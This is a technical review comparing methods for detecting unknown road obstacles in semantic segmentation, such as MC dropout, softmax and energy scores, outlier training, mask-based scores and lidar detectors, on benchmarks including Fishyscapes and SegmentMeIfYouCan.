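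By October 2020, the AP of MC dropout on Web had dropped to 35.8%. Since January of that year, some Web images have contained a pasted object of a known class, such as a car, in place of an anomalous one. This lowers the share of anomalous pixels and therefore the expected AP of any score. It doesn't explain the ten-point rise in MC dropout's FPR95, because the pasted cars and people fill only a small percentage of the normal pixels. The newer anomalous objects were probably harder for MC dropout to detect. Its AP was still a little over twice that of softmax entropy in all three rounds.

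### The accuracy of the dropout network

The dropout network has an mIoU of 73.8%, 6.5 points below the standard network. Blum and colleagues see a trade-off because most of the better anomaly detectors needed retraining with special losses, which made them worse at labelling known classes.

This explanation is doubtful for MC dropout, because the method needs dropout layers but no special loss. The standard network is a public model with an Xception-71 encoder, whereas Blum and colleagues trained the dropout network themselves, starting from the smaller Xception-65. Some of the 6.5 points may therefore come from the smaller encoder or a less successful training run.

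The same differences affect the anomaly results. Blum and colleagues do not report the softmax entropy of a single pass through the dropout network, so their table does not show how much of the gain comes from repeated passes and how much from the retrained network. Tian and colleagues' comparison showed that the AP of softmax entropy alone can differ by several points between networks.

Di Biase and colleagues reject the idea of a general trade-off between anomaly detection and segmentation accuracy. Their method, SynBoost, has the highest AP in the table and keeps the segmentation network's mIoU of 83.5% because it leaves that network unchanged, although it needs additional networks to detect anomalies.

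### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues tested more methods on more varied images. The next table gives their results on the two test sets in percent, with the encoder or network used for each score. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from a pixel's features to the nearest class average, and embedding density is the feature-based score from Fishyscapes. F1 is calculated at the component level, counting objects instead of pixels.

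| Score | Network | RoadAnomaly21 AP (chance 14.4) | FPR95 | F1 | RoadObstacle21 AP (chance 0.3) | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | WideResNet-38 | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| ODIN | WideResNet-38 | 33.1 | 71.7 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis | WideResNet-38 | 20.0 | 87.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| MC dropout | Xception | 28.9 | 69.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
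| Void classifier | Xception | 36.8 | 63.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Embedding density | Xception | 37.5 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| Ensemble | not listed | 17.7 | 91.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 |
| Image resynthesis | PSPNet | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| SynBoost | WideResNet-38 | 56.4 | 61.9 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 40.4 |

On RoadAnomaly21, MSP and MC dropout are effectively tied, with about twice the AP of a random score. Their 0.9-point difference in AP on 100 images means little, especially since retraining SynBoost on other data changed its AP by about five points from run to run.

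Counting objects shows a difference that is not visible in AP. The benchmark converts each score map into regions using the threshold that maximizes the method's pixel-level F1. At the most lenient overlap requirement, MC dropout found 87 of the 262 anomalous regions and MSP found 58, but MC dropout also produced 1,320 false regions, compared with 681 for MSP. MC dropout's F1, averaged over all overlap requirements, is therefore slightly lower.

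On RoadObstacle21, MC dropout did worse than MSP by every measure. It found 37 of the 388 obstacles and produced 2,782 false regions, while MSP found 133 and produced 1,494. Of these scores, only Mahalanobis was slower than MC dropout, which took 19.7 seconds per image. On the same graphics card, MSP took 1.2 seconds, image resynthesis 1.4 and SynBoost 2.1.

### Why MC dropout falls behind on RoadObstacle21

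Chan and colleagues point out that MC dropout, the void classifier and embedding density beat MSP on RoadAnomaly21 but lose to it on RoadObstacle21. These three scores have little in common except that they are the only ones in the table that Chan and colleagues list with the Xception network. On RoadObstacle21, FPR95 is below 17% for every score from the WideResNet-38 network and above 41% for every score from the Xception network.

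The network therefore probably explains much of MC dropout's poor result. RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, brick and wet roads, and the Xception network may perform poorly on surfaces that are absent from Cityscapes. This fits the earlier suggestion that dropout passes disagree on unfamiliar asphalt, but the passes of another network might disagree much less. The Xception network can still be a reasonable basis for anomaly detection on other datasets. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose roads resemble those in Cityscapes, embedding density has an AP of 61.7%, compared with 30.1% for MSP.

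A clean test would compute MSP from the dropout network as well, or add dropout to the WideResNet-38 network. Chan and colleagues did neither.

It isn't clear how much the two networks differ in accuracy. Chan and colleagues list an mIoU of 80.3% for the network behind MC dropout, but in Fishyscapes that figure belongs to the standard network, and the dropout network reached only 73.8%. They list 90.3% for WideResNet-38, while Di Biase and colleagues list 83.5% for what appears to be the same network. The two figures may come from different parts of Cityscapes, or the network may have been trained on some of the validation images. Depending on which figures are right, the network behind MSP is between 3 and 17 points more accurate than the one behind MC dropout.

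ODIN and MSP use the same network, which makes them easier to compare. ODIN's AP is about five points higher on both test sets. ODIN also has a higher AP than MC dropout on both, but those two methods use different networks.

### The ensemble's near-random results

In the tests by Chan and colleagues, an ensemble did far worse than MC dropout, although in theory it should do better. Its AP was three points above chance on RoadAnomaly21 and at chance, 0.3%, on the Lost and Found validation images.

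Even a weak score normally beats guessing by more than this, so the problem may lie in how the score was computed. On RoadAnomaly21, the benchmark usually discards predicted regions of fewer than 500 pixels. Without this filter, the ensemble produced about 1.5 million false regions in 100 images, compared with about 1,400 for MC dropout, so its score map must have consisted largely of isolated specks. Rounding error in the mutual information or poorly trained ensemble members could have caused this. Chan and colleagues report neither the ensemble's network nor its mIoU.

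The formula they print for mutual information has the same apparent sign error as the one in the Fishyscapes preprint, for both the ensemble and MC dropout. If their code followed the formula, neither score isolated disagreement among predictions.

Other studies did not find a similar failure in ensembles. In tests by Galesso and colleagues, an ensemble's entropy performed about as well as a single network's maximum logit. The SegmentMeIfYouCan result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles in general.

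### Where image resynthesis does well

Image resynthesis has a higher AP than both softmax confidence and MC dropout on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, but a lower AP than MC dropout on all three Fishyscapes datasets. On the Web images from October 2020, it also does worse than softmax entropy, with an AP of 12.5% against 16.6% and an FPR95 of 51.3% against 39.8%.

Chan and colleagues also ran their methods on two sets drawn from the Lost and Found recordings: the Fishyscapes validation images and the 1,043 test images of LostAndFound-NoKnown. Each cell gives AP, FPR95 and component-level F1, in percent.

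| Score | Fishyscapes validation, whole image (chance 0.3) | LostAndFound-NoKnown, road only (chance 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.6 / 40.5 / 1.8 | 30.1 / 33.2 / 13.4 |
| ODIN | 15.5 / 38.4 / 9.7 | 51.0 / 30.7 / 38.1 |
| MC dropout | 14.4 / 47.8 / 4.3 | 36.2 / 36.0 / 14.7 |
| Ensemble | 0.3 / 90.4 / 0.4 | 2.9 / 82.0 / 2.7 |
| Image resynthesis | 5.1 / 29.8 / 4.1 | 57.1 / 8.8 / 21.5 |
| SynBoost | 64.9 / 30.9 / 38.0 | 81.8 / 4.6 / 53.0 |

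Image resynthesis has the second-lowest AP in the table when the evaluation covers the whole image, but the second-highest when it covers only the road. The other scores also improve, partly because obstacles make up a larger share of the evaluated pixels, but most improve by much less. Many of the false alarms from resynthesis therefore seem to lie beside the road, where the generator has to draw buildings, trees and parked cars, which are harder to draw than empty road.

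Resynthesis does well on RoadAnomaly21, which also covers the whole image. But the average anomalous region there fills 4.1% of the image, compared with 0.13% in the Fishyscapes validation set. When resynthesis redraws a large object wrongly, the difference from the original can outweigh small errors in the background. Chan and colleagues found that methods generally outlined large objects better than small ones.

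The choice of images may also have helped image resynthesis. RoadAnomaly21 extends the web collection that Lis and colleagues made to test that method, and about a third of its images come from that collection. These were not training images, but they may contain more of the objects that resynthesis handles well than an independent collection would.

A better segmentation network does not seem to solve the problem on Lost and Found. The version that Chan and colleagues tested uses PSPNet and has an AP of 5.1% on the validation images. The version that Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt uses a more accurate network and a better generator, and has an AP of about 6% on the same images.

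Counting objects also makes the advantage of resynthesis over softmax scores less clear. On RoadObstacle21, resynthesis has more than twice the AP of MSP, but at the most lenient overlap requirement it found 102 obstacles, while MSP found 133. Resynthesis has a higher average F1 because it produced half as many false regions. ODIN has a higher F1 than resynthesis on all the road obstacle sets, including 38.1% against 21.5% on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

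### SynBoost and its training examples

SynBoost has the highest AP of the scores compared here on every test set, but unlike MSP, MC dropout and resynthesis, it was also trained on void regions of Cityscapes. These regions contain things similar to some of the test objects, and the ablation by Di Biase and colleagues showed that training on them helps a great deal.

Void pixels alone do not explain SynBoost's results. The void classifier has an AP of 10.3% on the Lost and Found test images, compared with 43.2% for SynBoost, and 9.2% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 70.3%. The segmentation network cannot explain SynBoost's lead over MSP in the tests by Chan and colleagues, because both methods used WideResNet-38. Most of that lead must come from the comparison network, the regenerated image and the uncertainty maps, together with the void examples.

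On RoadAnomaly21, SynBoost does worse than plain resynthesis on some measures. Its FPR95 is 61.9%, compared with 25.9% for plain resynthesis, and its component-level F1 is slightly lower.

Its results also vary between studies. On the same Lost and Found validation images, Di Biase and colleagues report an AP of 55% with a standard deviation of five points, while Chan and colleagues report 64.9%. On the hidden test images, the AP is 43.2%. The share of anomalous pixels is nearly the same in both sets, so the test images must be harder for other reasons. MSP and MC dropout also score lower on the test images, though their validation figures come from a different study and, for MSP, a different network. One method's validation result should therefore not be compared with another's test result.

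### What the benchmarks imply about energy

Neither study tested an energy score. One cannot calculate it from the published softmax results either.

The closest available comparison uses the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. Tian and colleagues measured an AP of 25.8% for energy with a ResNet-101 encoder and 16.1% with WideResNet-38. On the same images, Chan and colleagues reported 14.4% for MC dropout and 5.1% for image resynthesis. Energy therefore performs clearly better than resynthesis and at least about as well as MC dropout, and it needs only a single pass. With WideResNet-38, its lead over MC dropout is 1.7 points, which is too small to mean much when the results come from different studies.

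Energy would probably beat MSP's 15.7% AP on RoadObstacle21, since it beat MSP by a wide margin in Tian and colleagues' road-only test on the full Lost and Found set. It would then also be well ahead of MC dropout's 3.7%. However, the Lost and Found roads resemble those in Cityscapes, so we can't infer from them how energy behaves on gravel or brick.

The gain over MSP would probably be smaller on RoadAnomaly21. On the 60 web images that were later expanded into that dataset, the energy score was only about four points higher than MSP. A similar gain on RoadAnomaly21 would put energy near 32%, about 20 points below image resynthesis. Like MC dropout, energy would then outperform resynthesis on the small objects of Lost and Found but do worse than it on the large objects of RoadAnomaly21.

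## Outlier training and newer segmentation networks

Most of the evidence suggests that the weak benchmark results of softmax confidence and energy come from the networks that produce these scores, not from the scores themselves. The same softmax entropy detects unknown objects far better after the network is trained for a few epochs on stand-in anomalies, a practice called outlier exposure. Networks that predict whole regions instead of classifying single pixels also improve the results, though both changes help much more on some datasets than on others.

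### Training for high entropy

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, kept the entropy score and retrained the network. Ordinary training does not penalise a confident label on a sofa. Their method, maximized entropy, adds such a penalty. For pixels of known classes, the loss is still cross-entropy. For outlier pixels, it is

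L_out = −(1/K)(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_K)

and training minimises (1 − λ)·L_in + λ·L_out, where L_in is the cross-entropy on known pixels and λ sets the balance. L_out reaches its minimum, log K, when all classes are equally probable, which is also where softmax entropy peaks. With 19 classes the minimum is 2.94. If the network gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly, L_out is 7.10.

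Chan and colleagues took their outlier images from COCO, excluding any that showed Cityscapes classes such as people or cars, which left 46,751. In each epoch they added 297 of these, chosen at random, to the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They trained for four epochs with λ = 0.9, so training used at most 1,188 different outlier images.

The table gives their results for a DeepLabv3+ network with a WideResNet-38 encoder, on the full Lost and Found test set and the 30 validation images of Fishyscapes Static. Each cell shows AP, then FPR95, in percent.

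| Score | Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27 / 32 | 17 / 21 |
| Softmax entropy | 46 / 35 | 28 / 18 |
| ODIN | 46 / 45 | 39 / 12 |
| Mahalanobis | 48 / 27 | 55 / 14 |
| MC dropout | 55 / 21 | 26 / 23 |
| Softmax entropy after outlier training | 76 / 9 | 81 / 5 |

Outlier training added 30 points of AP on Lost and Found and 53 on Static. A second network, DualGCN, also improved on Lost and Found, from 36% to 51%.

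The table is also a fairer test of MC dropout than the two benchmark studies, because all the scores come from the same type of network. On Lost and Found, MC dropout has twice the AP of MSP and beats softmax entropy by nine points. On Static, it is two points behind entropy. Its very poor result on RoadObstacle21 is therefore probably due largely to the Xception network, but repeated passes don't consistently beat the entropy of a single pass.

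The retraining lowered the mIoU on known classes from 90% to 89% for DeepLabv3+ and from 80% to 76% for DualGCN. The 90% is probably inflated. According to Tian and colleagues, the network's developers used a non-standard validation split, so the network had probably trained on the standard validation images. A version trained with the standard split reaches 81.8%.

Chan and colleagues then added a filter for false alarms. They thresholded the entropy map, described each flagged region by its size, shape and softmax statistics, and used logistic regression to classify the region as a real object or a false alarm. On Lost and Found, outlier training and the filter together produced 598 errors (false regions plus missed objects), compared with 1,242 for the best entropy threshold alone. Most of this reduction comes from the filter, because applying it to the original network at the same entropy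 threshold cut the errors to 714. The test was also lenient, because the team fitted the regression to regions from Lost and Found, leaving out one at a time, and counted a single overlapping pixel as a detection.

Outlier training also improves detection in more varied scenes. In the results collected by He and colleagues, maximized entropy has an AP of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 15.0% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 28.0% and 72.0% for MSP. On RoadObstacle21, its AP is 85.1% and its FPR95 is 0.8%. By the earlier base-rate formula, about 27% of the pixels it flags at that rate belong to obstacles, compared with 1.7% for MSP.

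### PEBAL

PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning) trains the energy instead of the entropy. Tian and colleagues paste COCO objects into Cityscapes scenes and fine-tune only the network's last block. They object to using whole COCO images as outliers because those images don't show a familiar street around the object.

One part of the loss pushes known pixels below an energy of −12 and outlier pixels above −6:

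known pixel: max(0, E + 12)²

outlier pixel: max(0, −6 − E)²

The penalty is 6.25 for a known pixel with an energy of −9.5 and 16 for an outlier with an energy of −10. Unlike cross-entropy, these penalties control the overall level of the logits.

Another part gives the network a twentieth output for abstaining, that is, for declining to choose a known class. If y is the correct class of a pixel, the loss is

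−log(p_y + p_abstain / a), with a = E²

The paper prints this formula with its symbol for logits, but it only makes sense with probabilities, since a logit can be negative. Each pixel has its own penalty for abstaining, a. At an energy of −12, a is 144, and abstaining completely gives a loss of log 144, or 4.97. At −6 the loss is 3.58. Spreading the probability evenly over the 19 known classes gives a loss of only 2.94, so there is no advantage in abstaining at an ordinary kerb. The loss from abstaining falls as the energy rises towards zero, which is where the other part of the loss pushes the outliers.

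Two smaller terms encourage similar energies in neighbouring pixels and keep the energy values small. The abstention output helps during training but is not part of the anomaly score, which is the energy of the 19 known classes. Fine-tuning lowers mIoU by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

### Entropy and energy after the same training

Tian and colleagues trained the network with several versions of the loss, using the same pasted COCO objects, and tested each version on the full Lost and Found test set. The first two rows show the network before outlier training.

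| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, softmax entropy | 50.7% | 17.0% |
| None, energy | 66.4% | 15.7% |
| Entropy maximisation with an extra class | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Energy penalties | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Energy penalties and abstention with a per-pixel penalty | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| Full PEBAL | 78.3% | 0.8% |

Before outlier training, energy scores almost 16 points higher in AP than entropy. Afterwards, the version trained on energy scores only 1.2 points higher than the one trained on entropy, and its FPR95 is slightly higher. Abstention makes a larger difference than the choice between entropy and energy.

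The near tie is what the formulas predict. The logarithm of a softmax probability is log p_c = z_c + E, so the entropy loss on an outlier pixel equals

L_out = −E − (average logit)

If the average logit stays close to zero, as the earlier argument about training suggests, maximising entropy also raises the energy. When all 19 logits at an outlier pixel are zero, its energy is −2.94 and its maximum-logit score is 0. An ordinary road pixel with a top logit of 9.5 scores about −9.5 on both, so all three scores should separate the two pixels easily.

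Tian and colleagues did not include the maximum logit in their comparison, and their entropy version has an extra class that the method of Chan and colleagues lacks. They also do not say which score they computed from that version. The original maximized-entropy method, which uses whole COCO images, reached an AP of 71.2% and an FPR95 of 6.0% in their test. This is slightly better than their entropy version with pasted objects, so the ablation gives no evidence that pasting by itself helps on this test set.

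PEBAL loses its lead on unfamiliar roads. He et al. list an AP of 49.1% for PEBAL on RoadAnomaly21 but only 5.0% on RoadObstacle21, below even MSP's 15.7%. Energy may degrade more than entropy on gravel or wet asphalt, because an unfamiliar surface can lower all the logits while the *road* logit stays clearly the highest. Fine-tuning only the last block may also leave the network with features that represent such surfaces poorly. No experiment has isolated either explanation, but the result weakens the earlier estimate that plain energy would beat MSP on RoadObstacle21.

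### Networks that predict regions

A per-pixel network must divide a probability of one among its known classes at every pixel. Mask2Former works differently. It predicts a fixed number of masks, typically 100. Mask i gives each pixel a value m_i between 0 and 1 for how strongly the mask claims it. The mask as a whole also has one set of class probabilities P_i, which covers the known classes and an extra option, void. The score of class k at a pixel is

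h_k = m_1·P_1(k) + m_2·P_2(k) + … + m_N·P_N(k)

These class scores need not sum to one. If no mask covers a pixel, all its class scores are low, so the network can in effect reject the pixel.

Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, compared several ways of turning masks into an anomaly score. One, which they call AEM, takes the largest class score with its sign reversed, like the maximum logit. Their preferred score, EAM, first finds the highest known-class probability of each mask and then adds these up, weighted by how strongly each mask claims the pixel:

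s_EAM = −(m_1·max P_1(k) + … + m_N·max P_N(k))

An invented example with two masks shows the difference. The car mask assigns *car* a probability of 0.98, the building mask assigns *building* 0.98, and each assigns the remaining 0.02 to void.

| Pixel | Car mask, building mask | AEM | EAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known car | 0.98, 0.02 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| Border of car and building | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.98 |
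| Unknown object that no mask claims | 0.10, 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Unknown object that the car mask claims | 0.95, 0.02 | −0.93 | −0.95 |

EAM gives the border pixel a low anomaly score because the two masks together cover it fully, which removes a common false alarm of softmax scores. Neither score detects an unknown object covered by a confident mask, just as a per-pixel network's softmax score misses an object that the network confidently mislabels.

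Other detectors use the masks in related ways. RbA, short for "rejected by all", treats a region as anomalous if it fits none of the known classes. Mask2Anomaly computes the softmax for each mask, multiplies it by the mask's values and combines the results into a per-pixel MSP. Maskomaly needs no training beyond that of Mask2Former. It starts by treating every pixel as anomalous, then lowers the anomaly score of pixels covered by a confident mask. It then adds four masks found to respond to anomalies, which probably have to be chosen again for each newly trained network.

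The table combines results from Grcić and colleagues with those listed in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*. The Fishyscapes columns use the public validation images, and the last column uses the 60 web images that Lis and colleagues collected. Each cell shows AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | Outlier training | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static | 60 web images |
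|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | no | 17.2 / 35.7 | 53.1 / 40.9 | 73.2 / 28.9 |
| EAM | no | 52.0 / 20.5 | 87.3 / 2.1 | 66.7 / 13.4 |
| RbA | no | 61.0 / 10.6 | 59.1 / 17.7 | 78.5 / 11.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 69.4 / 9.5 | 95.2 / 0.8 | 79.7 / 13.5 |
| EAM | yes | 81.5 / 4.2 | 96.0 / 0.3 | 69.4 / 7.7 |
| RbA | yes | 70.8 / 6.3 | 75.5 / 3.5 | 85.4 / 6.9 |

On the web images, MSP with the older DeepLab networks had an AP of 16% to 21%. Even the methods without outlier training have at least three times that AP.

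However, EAM does worse on the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test images than on the validation images. Without outlier training, its AP is only 9.4% on the test images, compared with 52.0% on the validation images. With outlier training, its test AP is 63.5%, but its FPR95 is still 39.2%.

On RoadAnomaly21, EAM without outlier training has an AP of 76.3% but an FPR95 of 93.9%, close to the 95% expected from a random score. At 90% recall, its false-alarm rate is only 20%. The score therefore detects most anomalous pixels easily, but it ranks between 5% and 10% of them among the most familiar pixels in the dataset, presumably because masks confidently assign them to known classes. Grcić and colleagues observe that this happens when an unknown object resembles a known class. Because one mask covers a whole object, a single mistake can cause the method to miss the entire object.

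Outlier training largely fixes the problem on RoadAnomaly21, where it raises AP to 93.8% and cuts FPR95 to 4.1%. Grcić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20K, another general-purpose dataset, into street scenes and label the objects' pixels as void. This needs no new loss because a mask network's existing loss already penalizes any mask that includes void pixels, whereas cross-entropy in a per-pixel network ignores them.

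### Older scores on newer networks

A stronger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, does not by itself make per-pixel scores detect anomalies well. Grcić and colleagues took Mask2Former with Swin-L, a large transformer backbone, and replaced its mask decoder with ordinary per-pixel classification. The two versions segment the known classes almost equally well, with an mIoU of 83.2% for per-pixel classification and 83.5% for masks. The table gives their AP on the Fishyscapes validation images without outlier training.

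| Prediction | Score | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel | MSP | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Per pixel | Energy | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Per pixel | Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Masks | AEM with energy | 51.1% | 86.6% |
| Masks | AEM with the maximum | 51.2% | 86.2% |
| Masks | EAM with energy | 48.5% | 69.3% |
| Masks | EAM with the maximum | 52.0% | 87.3% |

All three per-pixel scores are worse here than on the older WideResNet-38 network, where energy reached 16.1% on Lost and Found and 41.7% on Static. Energy is also slightly worse than entropy here. With masks, energy and the maximum give almost the same results for AEM, but for EAM the maximum is better, by 18 points on Static.

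On the 60 web images, which show large objects, the per-pixel version reaches an AP of 49.3%, about twice the best maximum-logit and energy results from older networks. The larger backbone seems to help with an animal that fills much of the image but not with a small box on the road.

Backbone size still matters for mask networks, as does the number of masks. EAM's AP on Lost and Found falls from 52.0% to 20.8% with the smaller ResNet-50, and it reaches only 33.5% with 19 masks instead of 100.

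He and colleagues (2026) tested ODIN on Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone and found the same split by object size. On RoadAnomaly21, ODIN's AP rose to 91.5%, from 33.1% on the older network. On RoadObstacle21, AP more than doubled, to 47.8%. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP dropped to 1.4%, with an FPR95 of 81.1%. They do not make clear whether this network was trained on outliers, so the masks may not explain the whole gain.

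MSP does far better in Mask2Anomaly than it did in 2021. Its reported AP is 88.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 93.3% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 28.0% and 15.7% for the per-pixel version. Mask2Anomaly combines masks with outlier training and other changes, so these figures do not show how much each contributes.

Some newer detectors also still use softmax confidence. VL-Anomaly, by He and colleagues, adds three measures of familiarity, one of which is the mask network's softmax confidence, with a weight of 0.7. The other two compare image features with text descriptions of the known classes.

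Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, use MSP as a guide. The network's backbone is a large vision transformer with weights from DINOv2, a model that learned general visual features. They keep the segmentation part frozen and add a small branch for anomalies, which attends only to patches where one minus the largest class score is at least 0.1. Replacing this guide with a uniform map lowered AP on the 60 web images from 94.1% to 93.3% and raised FPR95 from 4.0% to 5.6%. The uncertainty map therefore helps, but the trained branch accounts for most of the performance. The guide also prevents the branch from attending directly to an object that the segmentation network labels with very high confidence.

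### Do stand-in outliers resemble real ones?

A detector trained on COCO objects may do well on a benchmark because the test objects resemble those in COCO. Chan and colleagues acknowledge some similarity in their own data. For example, their training outliers include cats, which share some visual features with the dogs in their test data. Grcić and colleagues warn that such overlap can make results look too good.

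Results from PEBAL suggest that the choice of outliers matters less than one might expect. Tian and colleagues trained it with outliers from only 1% of the COCO classes, meaning a single class such as dining tables or clocks. AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images was 53.6%, compared with 57.9% with outliers from 75% of the classes. The standard deviations over six runs were about three to four points.

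Grcić and colleagues pasted random square patches from other training images, which contain no unknown objects. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Pasted material | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static | 60 web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 / 20.5 | 87.3 / 2.1 | 66.7 / 13.4 |
| Patches of ordinary street scenes | 77.0 / 10.1 | 95.8 / 0.7 | 69.7 / 8.8 |
| Patches from a generative model | 80.6 / 4.5 | 91.9 / 0.9 | 68.9 / 8.4 |
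| ADE20K objects | 81.5 / 4.2 | 96.0 / 0.3 | 69.4 / 7.7 |

Patches of ordinary streets work almost as well as real objects. Part of the jump from the first row may come from Mapillary Vistas, a more varied collection of street scenes than Cityscapes, rather than from the outliers. The networks trained with outliers first learned the known classes from both datasets, while the network in the first row apparently used only Cityscapes.

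These results reduce the concern about overlap but raise another. If a square of road or wall can serve as an anomaly in training, the network may learn to detect anything that looks pasted in or out of place. Mu and colleagues similarly argue that training on COCO outliers teaches networks to react to unusual texture, so they miss a traffic cone or trash bin in the driving lane because its texture is familiar from the roadside.

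To counter this, Mu and colleagues moved objects that already appear in Cityscapes backgrounds onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 training images. On the 60 web images, LARAD reached an AP of 89.4% with COCO outliers alone, 92.1% after adding a set of road anomalies, and 94.1% after also adding the relocated objects. The last gain supports their argument only weakly, because each step also adds training data. The web images were also chosen to show unusual things such as animals and rocks, so they are a poor test of detecting familiar objects in the wrong place.

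### Current leading results

Mu and colleagues compare LARAD with recent detectors on five test sets. For each set, the table gives the highest AP they list and the same method's FPR95.

| Test set | Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| 60 web images | PixOOD | 96.4% | 4.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | PixOOD | 93.6% | 0.5% |
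| Fishyscapes Static | LARAD | 98.0% | 0.04% |

An FPR95 of 0.07% on RoadObstacle21 means that when the threshold catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, about four out of five flagged pixels belong to real obstacles.

No detector is best on every benchmark. PixOOD has the highest AP on Lost and Found but only 68.9% on RoadAnomaly21, with an FPR95 of 54.3%. LARAD reaches only 77.8% on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues say this is because it relies on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. Their examples of false alarms include distant mountains.

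The Fishyscapes figures need some caution because the table seems to mix validation and test results. It gives Mask2Anomaly an AP of 46.0% on Lost and Found, while *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* reports 69.4% on the validation images. The SegmentMeIfYouCan figures are more comparable because Mu and colleagues report results on that benchmark's hidden labels.

LARAD processes 13.8 images per second on an RTX 4090 graphics card, so its results do not depend on the repeated passes that make MC dropout slow.

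### Lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, so a detector scores points instead of pixels. Anomalies are even rarer in these scans than in road photographs. In the validation scans of Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a benchmark of real objects on roads, only 87,499 of about 194 million evaluated points are anomalous, so a random score would have an AP of 0.045%.

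*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compares its detector with two earlier ones, LIDO and REL, on these scans. LIDO learns the feature distribution of known classes and scores each point by how well it fits. REL trains with artificial outliers.

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| REL | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |

LIDO ranks more anomalous points near the top than REL does, but it also ranks more of them among ordinary points. AP and FPR95 conflicted in the same way for the logit scores on street photographs.

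ReinSeg keeps LIDO's scoring rule and adds information from eight cameras. It divides the ground into a grid, retrieves relevant features from the camera images for each occupied cell, and uses them to adjust the lidar features. The adjustment cannot exceed 10% of a feature vector's length, so the features stay close to those the scoring rule was designed for. The camera information accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points of AP that ReinSeg gains over LIDO. The rest comes from adapting the lidar network to STU, partly with artificial outliers drawn from the edges of the known classes' feature distributions.

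Even with this improvement, the detector flags about 247 normal points for every anomalous one when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous points. For LIDO, the ratio is about 810 to one.
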